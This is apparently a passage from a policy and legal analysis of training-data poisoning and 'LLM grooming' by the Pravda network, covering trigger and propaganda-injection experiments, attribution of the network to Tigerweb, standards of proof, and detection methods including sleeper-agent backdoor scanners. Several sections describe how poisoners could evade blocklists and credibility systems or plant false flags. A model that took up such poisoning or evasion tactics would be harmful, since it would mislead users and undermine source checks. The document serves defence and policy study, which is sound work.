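Triggers probably need so few documents because a made-up phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model can learn about it only from the planted documents. By contrast, a huge number of pages contradict a false account of how the war in Ukraine began.

The best evidence on this harder task comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a Nature article mainly about Chinese state media. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on news articles that Chinese officials had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. After 64,000, the model switched from calling China an autocracy to calling it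 a democracy. Scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same subjects.

Planted text can change a model's account of a major political subject, but the experiment made this easier than usual. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese, and the researchers added the articles in a concentrated block after the model's original training, whereas a propagandist's pages would be scattered among billions of others. The effect was also weaker in most other languages. A network that wanted to change what a leading model says about Ukraine in English would presumably need far more text, though it might need much less in a language with little web text.

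Governments that control their own media already publish on that scale. Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents in a large open dataset, or 1.64% of its Chinese portion, matched text the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, almost 24% matched. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up a substantial share of all web data in several languages with little text online, up to 17.8% in Uyghur.

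Commercial models show signs of this influence. When nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to be more favourable to governments with tight control of the media when answering in the national language. Waight and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the language comparisons on newer models. They acknowledge that each finding could have another explanation, such as the attitudes of people who write in a language, but they think state control of the media best explains all the findings together.

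However, most of this material is not data poisoning. Chinese officials wrote it for human readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on models has so far been unintentional. A law against data poisoning would not cover it. Requiring developers to check their sources could, but would raise the question of whether a state's official view of itself counts as corrupt data.

Legislators therefore need different evidence for different duties. The trigger experiments support security testing in systems where one hidden fault could be dangerous. For example, someone might try to make the triage software in Lyon misjudge any patient whose notes contain a certain phrase. The experiments give much less support to a general duty to remove propaganda. They also don't show that the remedy seller's few hundred fake case reports would succeed, since those reports would compete with every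 accurate page about sudden headaches.

The audits support a duty for providers to take more care with live searches on subjects that few sources cover. False answers to such searches are well documented, and a provider can easily reduce the harm by making its chatbot say when only one side has reported something.

It is harder to judge whether a model would learn an invented event, such as Zelenskyy's phone call, from its training data. The story involves no trigger, but few pages contradict it, so a modest number of copies might be enough. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Waight and colleagues tested a story of this kind. Propagandists have little reason to rely on training, though, because a false story can reach a model sooner through live search.

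## Whether the source and the effect can be proved

An audit can show that a chatbot repeated a false claim without showing where the claim came from. Some laws require proof of who planted the material and on whose behalf (actor attribution), and others require proof that the material caused a particular output or harm (effect attribution). Investigators are fairly good at finding the company behind a website. Tracing a chatbot's answer to a page is easy when the chatbot links to that page, but nearly impossible for outsiders when the answer comes from the model's weights.

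| Instrument | Must someone prove who planted the text? | Must someone prove that it affected an output? |
|---|---|---|
| EU listing | Yes, with a link to Russian government policy | No |
| Prosecution for foreign interference | Yes | No |
| Prosecution for damaging a computer | Yes | Yes |
| Damages claim against the poisoner | Yes | Yes, and that harm followed |
| Damages claim against the developer | Not by name | Yes, and that harm followed |
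| Developer's or search engine's duty to manage risks | No | No |

A developer therefore can't excuse a failure to check its data by saying that nobody has tied Tigerweb to Moscow.

### How VIGINUM traced the network to Tigerweb

VIGINUM began with one site, the French Pravda portal. The portal and its four sister sites had the same design, page code and outgoing links, and shared one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. The investigators then found 41 sites on neighbouring addresses that were aimed at Ukrainian towns, used the same browser-tab icon and had "ZOV", a Russian pro-war slogan, in their code. They also used the Pravda addresses to find 147 older sites with local Russian and Ukrainian news.

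Archived copies of the older sites identified their maker, though the current sites didn't. According to the second part of VIGINUM's report, some had Tigerweb's logo at the bottom of the page, after the Russian words for "development and technical support". Others gave a Gmail address that belonged to Yevgeny Shevchenko, Tigerweb's head. On Tigerweb's website, a link for the city of Luhansk led to a page whose address contained the name of one of the network's portals. DFRLab later confirmed the logo on two archived sites and found a review from the network's Crimean news site about ordering a news aggregator from Tigerweb.

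Most of these clues would be weak alone, because unrelated customers of a large web host can share an IP address and web designers reuse code. Together, the clues are convincing, especially since somebody registered 30 of the portals within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. The old logos are particularly good evidence, because nobody in 2016 had an obvious reason to frame Tigerweb for a network that did not yet target the West.

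The logos were on the older sites, though, and the connection to the Pravda portals depends on the shared servers, icon and design. A logo also only shows who built a site, and the builder may not decide what it publishes. If the review that DFRLab found is genuine, someone other than Tigerweb ordered at least one of the sites, although Tigerweb could have written the review itself.

### What VIGINUM left open

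VIGINUM concluded that Tigerweb and its directors helped create the network, and that it met the criteria for foreign digital interference. It suggested that Tigerweb might be working for an operator whose identity was "not known at this stage", and did not conclude that the Russian state was in charge.

The evidence of a state connection is circumstantial. For about a year from March 2015, Shevchenko worked at Krymtechnologii, a company under the information ministry of Russian-occupied Crimea. The company built a website celebrating the annexation. The network also changed its editorial line the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This evidence is consistent with state direction, but also with a patriotic businessman who wanted to help or hoped to be paid.

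VIGINUM also saw similarities between Tigerweb's network and Inforos, a group of websites that the United States believes Russian military intelligence runs. Both networks added few sites between late 2013 and late 2018, but VIGINUM attributes Tigerweb's pause to Shevchenko's job at Krymtechnologii and the launch of his company. The Pravda sites republished posts from a Telegram channel run by a contributor to an Inforos-linked site, but they republish many pro-Russian channels. 304 automated X accounts from the Doppelgänger operation also shared six links to Pravda articles. Whoever ran those accounts evidently found the articles useful, but may have had no contact with Tigerweb.

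Some later accounts have been less careful. EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's website on Russian disinformation, cites VIGINUM's investigation but states as fact that the Kremlin is engaged in LLM grooming.

### Statements of reasons as evidence

When the Council lists someone, it publishes a short statement of reasons. This statement is an allegation rather than proof, but the Council should have a file of evidence to support it. The listed person can ask to see that file.

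The statements vary greatly in detail. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) gives Tigerweb only two vague sentences but accuses Aleksey Shavrov, a military intelligence officer, of instructing a named associate to place articles in European media and paying for the work. Some later entries are also specific. A draft of the June 2026 listings, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2026), cites an independent investigation that found RT had paid the influencer Alexandra Jost an average of 170,000 roubles (about $2,000) a month in early and mid-2024. The entries for several other commentators rely mainly on what they have said in public.

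The November 2026 entry for the Social Design Agency is much stronger than Tigerweb's. According to The Insider, the Council alleges that the Russian presidential administration finances and controls the agency's campaigns. The Council also alleges that Kiriyenko approves major foreign operations and that other officials, including Sofia Zakharova of the Kremlin's communications technology directorate, oversee the work daily.

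Other governments have made similar allegations. Export Compliance Daily's *US Sanctions Russian Companies Involved in 'Malign' Foreign Influence* (2024) reports that American officials accused the agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, of acting "at the direction" of the Russian presidential administration. The UK government's *New UK action against foreign information warfare* describes the agency as "tasked and funded directly by the Russian state". The Insider obtained hacked correspondence between the agency and the administration, along with internal documents. The agency's staff called their fabricated photographs, videos and documents "augmented reality", which is good evidence that they knew the material was false. Nobody has published comparable documents from Tigerweb.

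This agreement is reassuring, but the governments may have relied partly on the same leaked files. Hackers can alter documents, and a contractor has reason to exaggerate its closeness to the Kremlin. The FBI's copy of Gambashidze's meeting notes helps because it also shows regular dealings with the presidential administration.

The Council can also be careless in identifying the people it accuses. The Insider's *Half of the Russians in new EU sanctions package listed with incomplete* (2026) found that, of the 30 people in the November listing, 29 had no passport number and 16 had no date of birth. The entry for an Elena Grigoreva has neither, and no patronymic. Russia's business register alone has 1,361 active and inactive sole traders with that name. By contrast, the Council identified Shevchenko by a tax number that VIGINUM had already published, so nobody should confuse him with a namesake.

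A larger package from October, mostly unrelated to propaganda, raises more doubts. Lyndell, Panov and colleagues (2026), in *Copy-paste from Brussels*, found that the Council had justified 1,569 listings with two standard phrases, and they suspect that officials drafted parts of the text with a language model. EU judges expect reasons specific to the person, and a phrase that would fit hundreds of people gives them little to check.

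### Three standards of proof

The leading case on EU sanctions listings is *Kadi II* (2013). Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged a freeze on his assets over alleged links to al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and that the authorities must supply it if the person sues. One well-founded reason can be enough if it would justify the listing by itself. Kadi won because some of the allegations were too vague and the authorities had produced no evidence for the others.

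This standard sets no percentage. EU judges look for a set of specific and consistent indications, and they have accepted press reports and other public sources as evidence. The evidence that Tigerweb runs the network would very probably satisfy them. The Council might have more trouble showing that the company implements Russian government policy, though it could point to the mass republication of articles from state news agencies and the change after the invasion. It would need more than the argument that everyone in Putin's Russia serves the state. Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026) reports a ruling that the country's autocratic regime is not a sufficient reason to freeze the assets of companies linked to Russia.

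Tigerweb does not appear to have sued, and the time limit for doing so is only a little over two months. Lester (2026), in *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*, reports that Xavier Moreau, whom the Council listed under the same rules, lost his case because he filed too late. A listed party can usually challenge each renewal of its listing, but it may stay on the list even if it wins. The EU's General Court annulled two decisions to keep the former Russian senator Oleg Tkach on a sanctions list, but he remained on it, according to Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026).

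A claimant seeking damages in England must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. American civil courts normally apply the same test, while German judges must be personally convinced, though not absolutely certain. The archived logos and email address would probably persuade a court in any of the three countries that Tigerweb built the older sites.

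A criminal conviction in England or the United States requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the same evidence would leave serious gaps. Tigerweb's website presents a man called Denis as its founder and boss. VIGINUM identified him as Yevgeny Shevchenko's brother and thinks the two may have started the company together, although only Yevgeny appears in the company register. The Council could list the company without settling which brother did what, but a prosecutor would have to show what each defendant did and intended.

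### When Russia itself would be responsible

Even strong proof of what a contractor did doesn't automatically make Russia responsible for it. The usual rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and intelligence services. Under Article 8, it is also responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

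The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A UN war crimes tribunal later proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised groups, but the court rejected it for state responsibility in 2007.

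Kiriyenko is a state official, so an approval he gives in that role is Russia's act. If the Council's allegation is correct, an operation that the Social Design Agency carried out on his instructions could be Russia's act too. Nobody has published an instruction to Tigerweb, and regular funding would not prove control of what it published.

The EU's listing criterion is easier to meet, because supporting Russian government policy is enough. A volunteer who spread Kremlin material could be listed even if Russia was not legally responsible for what they published.

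Russia is responsible only if it also broke an international obligation. The most obvious candidate is the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but a breach requires coercion, which the court in *Nicaragua* called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. Arming rebels is coercive, but publishing slanted war news for crawlers is an attempt to persuade or deceive that leaves the target state free to make its own decisions.

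Some scholars argue that deception on a large enough scale is coercive because it takes away a real choice. The argument is strongest if a state gets chatbots to give voters the wrong election date, because anyone misled would lose their vote. It is much weaker for a false story about Ukrainian soldiers. No international court has adopted this view for propaganda, and Russia doesn't accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a ruling against Russia is unlikely. Governments can still expel diplomats or refuse visas without proving that Russia broke international law.

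### Linking an answer to a page

Several methods can connect an output to planted text. The easier ones provide little evidence that the text caused the output, and the better ones require access that usually only the developer has.

| Method | Cost | Main source of error | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the links in an answer | Almost nothing | The chatbot may link to a page it did not use, or use one without linking to it | Yes |
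| Searching a crawl archive | Low | The developer may have filtered the page out or collected it elsewhere | Yes, but only to show that the page was available |
| Matching text with OLMoTrace | Low once the data is indexed | It misses paraphrases and translations, and a match may be a coincidence | No |
| Estimating influence | High | The calculation relies on rough approximations | No |
| Retraining without the suspect pages | Up to the full cost of the model | Results vary by chance, and copies may remain in the data | No |

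In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMoTrace, a tool for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. OLMoTrace searches that data for long passages that appear word for word in a model's answer, and shows the matching documents within seconds. Its developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool would also miss many traces of the Pravda network, because the network publishes translations and models usually restate claims in new words.

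Influence estimates address causation more directly. They ask how much more or less likely an answer would be if a document had counted slightly more in training. The standard approximation is:

influence ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the direction in which training on the document moves the model's weights, and gₐ is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The matrix H measures how much each change in the weights would worsen the model's fit to the training data as a whole. A document has a large positive influence if it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely and does little to worsen the fit to the other data.

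Nobody can calculate H exactly for a model with billions of weights. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used approximations to study models with up to 52 billion weights, and they needed both the weights and the training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), by Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google, found that the documents with the most estimated influence on a factual answer often did not state the fact, and that an ordinary text search was better at finding documents that did. A claimant who identified a Pravda article containing the exact falsehood might therefore find that the calculation ranked other documents as more influential.

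A court would ask what the model would have produced without the planted pages, and retraining comes closest to answering that. The developer would train one version with the pages and one without, and preferably repeat both, because chance also affects what a model learns. One training run for a leading model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An expert witness could use a small model instead, but this would show that such pages can produce such an answer, not that they did so in the product the claimant used.

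Outsiders can sometimes rule out a page as the source of a model's claim by comparing dates. If an older model whose training data ends before the page appeared makes the same claim with web search turned off, that model can't have learned it from the page. If only newer models make the claim, the page is a possible source, but so is everything else published in the meantime. An unusual mistake would narrow the possibilities. For example, a chatbot that called France's former foreign minister "the Column" would very probably have picked up the Pravda network's bad translation.

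### A listed firm that seems to have published first

Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Ghent, without giving any links, that Belgium has secretly agreed to send 3,000 soldiers to Odesa. The Belgian government denies it. The oldest known page with the claim appeared on a Pravda site in March 2026, eight months after the EU listed Tigerweb. By the evening of the day it appeared, 41 pages carried the story, 12 of them on Pravda sites.

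If the user saved the conversation, the record is good evidence of what the chatbot said. The government's denial is evidence that the claim is false, and the investigations by VIGINUM and DFRLab are good evidence that Tigerweb was involved in publishing it. The Council could cite the page as another reason to keep Tigerweb on its list.

Tigerweb is much less likely to have invented the story. The network only republishes other sources and usually names them at the bottom of the article, so the Pravda page probably came from a Telegram post that its author may since have deleted. A site's operators can also change the date on an article, and an archived copy proves only that the page existed by the time somebody archived it.

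There is also no proof that the chatbot learned the claim from Tigerweb. It might have searched the web without showing its sources, or made a plausible guess. Even if the developer found all 41 pages in its training data, a model retrained without Tigerweb's 12 might still give the same answer because of the other 29. A court would then have to decide whether Tigerweb was also responsible for those 29, which would depend partly on how many had copied Tigerweb's version.

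A claimant would still need to show a loss, and a government that wanted to hold Russia responsible would need evidence of instructions or control. A damages claim would almost certainly fail. But the AI Office could ask the developer how it filters known propaganda sites, because that question doesn't depend on where this story came from.

If the chatbot had linked to the Pravda page, its provider's records could show that it fetched the page just before answering and what the page contained at the time. That would be strong evidence of the effect. Vetted researchers might be able to get such records under the DSA, but the records would not show who wrote the original story or why.

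### False flags and innocent copies

A poisoner can also leave clues that point to somebody else. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces suggesting North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Imitating the Pravda network would be easier, because VIGINUM published details of the network's icon and code in 2024 and anyone can now put them on a new site. A political campaign could use such a site to smear an opponent and let Moscow take the blame. Archived pages from before 2024, payment records and control of the network's servers are harder to fake.

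Developers also have a reason to blame Russia, since they would rather say that a hostile state caused their model's false answer than admit that the model generated it without any interference. An investigator should therefore ask for a developer's records rather than rely on its account.

Innocent copying is probably a more common problem than false flags. Radio Prima published the story about Zelenskyy's phone call before the Pravda sites did, but this doesn't show that anyone at the station worked for Russia or knew the story was false. A blogger who reposts a Pravda article may believe it. Matching text shows only that somebody copied it, so investigators need evidence of common control, such as shared servers, accounts or payments, to treat a site as part of the network.

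This matters less to a developer that is removing duplicates of a known falsehood, since the text is equally false on every site. It matters a great deal if the developer blocks whole domains or the Council freezes assets, because a local radio station could disappear from chatbots' answers, or lose access to its bank account, for running one false story.

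## Who should have to look for corrupted data

Somebody has to find a planted page before anyone can block it, and a careless search will get honest sites blocked too. Independent researchers and a few government agencies have found most of the known planted pages, but they can't change a chatbot's answers, and the companies that can have less reason to look.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. When several parties could have prevented an accident, the law should therefore put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the one that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose trains keep hitting cattle, and the railway could fence the line for less than the farmers would spend on watching their herds. If the railway has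 to pay for the dead cows, it will build the fence. Courts use the Hand formula to decide whether one defendant should have taken a precaution, whereas Calabresi compares everyone who could have taken one.

Tigerweb, the poisoner, could prevent the harm at no cost by not publishing, but the law can seldom make it pay. The choice among the other parties depends partly on what it would cost each of them to look, but whoever finds a planted page must also be able to act on it and shouldn't have a strong reason to keep quiet.

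| Who would look | What they can see | What looking costs | What they can fix | What they gain by staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data | Computing, staff and lost honest text | The next model | Less evidence for people who sue it |
| Dataset maker | The pages it copied | Little per page, but a lot for a small non-profit | Future releases, for many developers at once | No disputes over exclusions |
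| Chatbot provider | Users' questions and the pages fetched | Little for known sites | Live search, within hours | No admission that its answers were wrong |
| Search engine or platform | Links, rankings and accounts | Little extra, since it already fights spam | Rankings and recommendations | Less pressure to remove more |
| Wikipedia's volunteers | Edits and their sources | Unpaid time | The article, but not copies already taken | Very little |
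| State agency | Company records and intelligence | Specialist staff | Little directly, but it can warn and sanction | Protection for secret sources |
| Independent researcher | Public pages and chatbots' answers | Mostly labour | Nothing directly | Very little, since findings attract attention |

Developers may need only modest computing power to look for corrupted data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. A list of suspicious terms was enough to clear more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then checked the rest, using an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training. Propaganda would be harder to find this way, because a false report of a battle uses much the same words as an accurate one.

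Dataset makers could search for corrupted data so that each developer doesn't have to repeat the work. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open dataset, and all the documents in two other datasets. Common Crawl could publish warnings about suspicious domains and leave the deleting to developers, which would keep its archive intact for researchers.

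It makes little sense to legally require Wikipedia's volunteers to look for corrupted data, because they could stop editing. They also seem to keep propaganda out well without such a requirement. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), coders read 2,183 search results on pro-Kremlin themes in nine languages. Only 3% of the Wikipedia pages supported the propaganda, compared with around 20% of pages from news and government sites, though the sample included only about a hundred Wikipedia pages.

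For live search, Calabresi's test points fairly clearly to the chatbot provider, which knows which pages its chatbot fetched and can block a site the same day. The provider's choice of sources also makes a difference. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a German test of 675 queries in which ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude and Gemini relied more on government and civil society sources. Claude also cited Pravda domains several times.

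The answer is less clear for training, because the cheapest method may need several parties. A search engine can spot a suspicious group of sites, Common Crawl can find their pages in its archive, and a developer can leave those pages out, but none of them can do the whole job cheaply alone. The law also has to distinguish a company that develops a model from one that puts it on the market under its own name. The AI Act often treats them together and uses "provider" for both, so *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) gives the two roles different names.

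A bigger difficulty is that nobody can put a reliable price on a false belief about a war. Wrongly deleting an honest newspaper from the training data mostly harms the newspaper and its readers, so a developer that counts only its own expenses may delete too much. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested a version of the test that doesn't require a court to calculate these costs. It puts the loss on whoever is best placed to compare them and act on the result. This points to developers and chatbot providers, because they can measure what a filter removes and how it changes a model's answers. They also have the most to gain from saying nothing about corruption they find, so a duty to look for corrupted data would be weak unless they had to keep records for an outsider to inspect.

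### What detection can do now

The simplest method is to block sites with a bad reputation. Tonneau and colleagues merged four public lists of propaganda domains and compared the result with their coders' judgements. The merged list caught only 35% of the pages that supported a pro-Kremlin narrative, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative in question. The list worked much better for Russian pages than for German or Hindi ones.

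These figures somewhat exaggerate the failure of blocklists against poisoning. Of the supportive pages that the list missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe. A columnist who believes this is not poisoning data, and a filter against poisoning should not remove the article. Conversely, a Pravda page may be part of a grooming campaign even if it contains no propaganda on the subject of the search.

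Language models can classify a page by its content instead of its web address. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model in the study, found 69% of the pages that supported a narrative, but 27% of the pages it flagged did not support one. Smaller models often mistook a page that discussed a narrative for one that endorsed it. The human coders sometimes disagreed about this too, especially on broad questions such as whether Western media censor important information.

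Even GPT-5.4 would make too many mistakes if a developer used it to delete pages automatically. In the study, 18% of the pages supported the propaganda. If only 2% of a developer's pages about Russia did, and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 1,400 of the 2,000 supportive pages in a set of 100,000. It would also flag about 5,400 other pages, so roughly four in five deletions would be mistakes.

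New sites are harder to judge because they have no reputation. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that rates sites from their articles without using the sites' names. It checks the articles for false claims, propaganda, bias and misleading headlines, and gives more weight to recent ones. The system put 92% of 60 test sites in the correct one of three credibility classes, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5 using its existing knowledge of the sites. Half of the test sites were new, and the others were represented only by recent articles.

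This is the most promising result for unlisted domains, but the test covered only ordinary sites in English, not sites designed to fool the system. In a separate test, the system rated Fox News as highly credible because it had seen only one article, which was unobjectionable. The reference data gave Fox News a low rating. A poisoner could exploit this weakness by publishing accurate news first, as many CopyCop sites did. The system also checks facts with a Google search, but that won't help much with an invented event that no reporter has covered.

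Comparing text across sites can reveal that many of them carry the same story, though translation and rewriting make this harder. Ordinary duplicate removal, by contrast, deletes extra copies and may leave one behind. In a simulation, Graf and colleagues found that it made no difference to whether their planted text survived.

Investigators can also look at links, servers and page code, as VIGINUM did. Eldifrawi and colleagues point out that methods based on connections between sites struggle with a new domain that has none. The labelled data in *CrediBench* (2025), a project that maps links between websites, includes 31,540 malware domains but only 2,221 unreliable ones from lists of misinformation sites. A system could therefore achieve high accuracy by detecting malware while still missing most propaganda.

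Ownership records can help connect sites or show that an old domain has changed hands. But many honest owners keep their names out of public records, and a poisoner can register through an intermediary. No recent study appears to have measured how often these checks link innocent sites to a network.

Tests of the finished model mostly look for hidden triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful test can't assume anything about the trigger or the behavior it sets off. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the company's scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

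Other tests suggest caution about such figures. The scanner relies partly on a poisoned model revealing traces of its trigger when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines the weights instead. As first published, its statistic wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training settings differed from those on which the published error rate was based. After a correction, the method flagged neither and still caught every poisoned model in that test.

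None of these scanners would show that a model had absorbed ordinary propaganda, so researchers have to test for that by questioning the model. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) found that, with web search turned off, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus gave answers in Russian confirming that Romania had annulled its election, but answers in English and Romanian denying it. The result shows a fault in what the model learned, but not that anyone planted false data.

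Few developers have described what they do about known networks, and Tilde is the clearest exception. Bergmanis and colleagues report that it removed the Pravda network and other domains in all languages, using lists that included one from Latvia's media regulator. They call this a legal obligation, although the EU's broadcasting ban does not clearly apply to training. They know of no earlier language model whose developer filtered out state propaganda in this way. They say some contamination probably remains, and they haven't tested the model for political bias, so it is unclear how well the filter worked.

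The makers of the leading chatbots do not appear to have published anything as specific. RSF's tests, reported by The Insider, show that most of these companies were not blocking RT and Sputnik by name in the summer of 2026.

### A shared exclusion list

GDI proposes a "dynamic exclusion list" of sites attributed to hostile states, which its compilers would keep updating. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Without the list, Claude's searches returned at least one of those sites for 30 of 34 answers. With the list, they did so for only one. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claim, which it did in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, presumably because other pages carried the same stories. The test was small, but it suggests that a list is better at keeping out banned sources than at correcting answers.

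GDI could run the list itself, but it has a financial interest in the idea. According to the Wikipedia entry *Global Disinformation Index*, GDI's funders include technology companies that license its exclusion list. To its credit, GDI calls the list only a partial solution and published a result that doesn't help sell it.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI, 2025) says its principles are neutrality, independence and transparency, but the Daily Wire and others have accused it of political bias. A site on a private list would have no automatic right to a hearing. To be fair, GDI would have to tell a site that it was listed and why, and let it appeal to a panel that GDI did not appoint. If a public authority ran the list instead, a site could go to court, but a small publisher might lose most of its readers before the court ruled.

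Poisoners would respond to blocking by registering new domains or getting other people to repeat their stories. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how Storm-1516, a Russian operation, spreads its stories through so many layers of fringe outlets that they eventually reach search results. Blocking the site that first published a story would not remove the later versions.

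Openly Russian sources are easy to put on a list, but labeling them would often be better than excluding them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4% in Latvian. Most of those sources were overt state media and institutions, but the answers were generally factual, and a chatbot may have good reason to cite the Kremlin's website for what the Kremlin announced. The assistants rarely labeled such sources.

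### Cooperation between companies

*Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the EU official Chiara Zannini wanted developers to work together to identify grooming. There is a good economic argument for this. If OpenAI pays investigators to expose a network and publishes the result, Google and Mistral can block the network for free, so each company has a reason to let the others pay.

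The companies could run a joint group themselves, or the European Commission could convene one. A group run by the companies would act faster but might keep embarrassing findings private. It could also leave a wrongly accused site without an alternative, because every major chatbot might drop it on the same day. The group would need a single place for appeals and a rule that a successful appeal applies to every member.

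The members could share information as cybersecurity teams do. Those teams exchange "indicators", such as the address of a malicious server or the fingerprint of a harmful file. A 2015 American law encouraged this by protecting companies from some lawsuits over sharing. For grooming, the indicators could be domains, server addresses, advertising accounts and distinctive pieces of page code. In 2023, organisations that study foreign influence formed a sharing centre of this kind, FIMI-ISAC, which AI companies could join or copy.

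The comparison is limited because a shared server address proves little about an article, whereas a file that destroys data is harmful on any computer. Poisoners could also change their servers and code once they noticed that companies were blocking them, or put a known network's icon on a rival's site to get that site blocked. Each indicator should therefore come with the evidence behind it, a level of confidence and an expiry date. Members should treat a single match as a reason to investigate the material rather than delete it.

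### Crawl records and a public data trust

A more modest proposal is for every crawler operator to record the address of each page it copies, the time of copying, and a digital fingerprint of the content. Common Crawl already publishes such information, which let DFRLab count Pravda pages in the archive. Developers with private crawlers could keep similar records and show them to a regulator on request.

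Records make poisoning easier to repair, though they don't prevent it. When researchers expose a network, a developer could check whether it had trained on the network's pages. Fingerprints would also help the developer detect that a new owner had replaced the pictures at an old address. Timing matters for Wikipedia because a periodic snapshot can capture a bad edit that volunteers reverse a few minutes later. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues have suggested taking snapshots at unpredictable times, or waiting long enough for editors to catch the change.

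Recording a site's pages does not accuse it of wrongdoing, so the site would need a way to appeal only if a company used the record to exclude it. A poisoner could show crawlers a different page from the one people see, but the record would preserve the page the crawler received. Developers are more likely than publishers to resist keeping these records, because copyright claimants would want them too.

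*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a much more ambitious scheme, in which a national data trust would crawl the web and license the data to commercial developers. A board of trustees would run the trust for the public and report regularly to the legislature. Chan and colleagues mainly want developers to share their revenue with the people whose work they use, but the trust could also check the data for planted material once for everyone. It would verify that participating developers trained only on its data, so they couldn't avoid its checks by crawling the web themselves.

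Chan and colleagues leave the details of governance for later. A trust that excluded publishers would need to publish its criteria and allow appeals to a court or an independent tribunal. Poisoners would study those criteria and write pages that satisfied them. One mistake by the trust could affect every model trained on its data, and a government that controlled the trustees could keep its critics' writing out of all those models. The trust also wouldn't protect chatbots that search the live web.

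### A duty to search or a duty to act on notice

The main disagreement is over whether a company has a duty to search for planted material before anyone complains, or only a duty to act once someone identifies it. Web hosts have a similar duty to act on notice under the DSA.

Supporters of a notice system can point to the error rates, since a company that has to search will flag many honest pages and may delete them to be safe. A person who complains about a story often knows the facts. Supporters of a duty to search reply that notice leaves the work to people with little money and no access to training data. Publishing a correction may also achieve nothing. Armenian fact-checkers exposed the fake videos of rock stars in March 2026, but months later, Hovhannisyan and colleagues still found chatbots affirming the same narrative. A notice system needs an address for complaints and a deadline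 for answering them.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 somebody starts a Dutch-language site about life around Antwerp and publishes accurate local news there for three weeks. On 22 March the site publishes an invented story that a hospital is turning away Belgian patients to keep beds free for wounded Ukrainian soldiers. Eleven other new sites copy the story that evening, and none of the twelve is on any list.

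A company with a duty to search would not find the site on a blocklist, and three weeks of accurate articles might have earned it a good rating. Its recent registration and hidden owner would prove nothing. The best clue would be the twelve nearly identical stories that appeared on new domains in one evening, which would be enough for a chatbot provider to treat the stories as a single unconfirmed source.

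A developer could hold back pages from very new domains until a later crawl. That would give others time to expose sites that publish corrupted data, but it would also delay honest new sites, and a patient poisoner could register domains a year in advance. A developer that takes reasonable steps and still misses corrupted data should not be liable.

If the only duty were to act on notice, neither company would have to do anything until somebody complained. Suppose the hospital discovers the story on 5 April and sends the chatbot provider a denial. The chatbot may have repeated the story for two weeks by then, but the provider can check the denial and correct live search within hours. It should also let the site reply, because a hospital that really was turning patients away might send the same denial.

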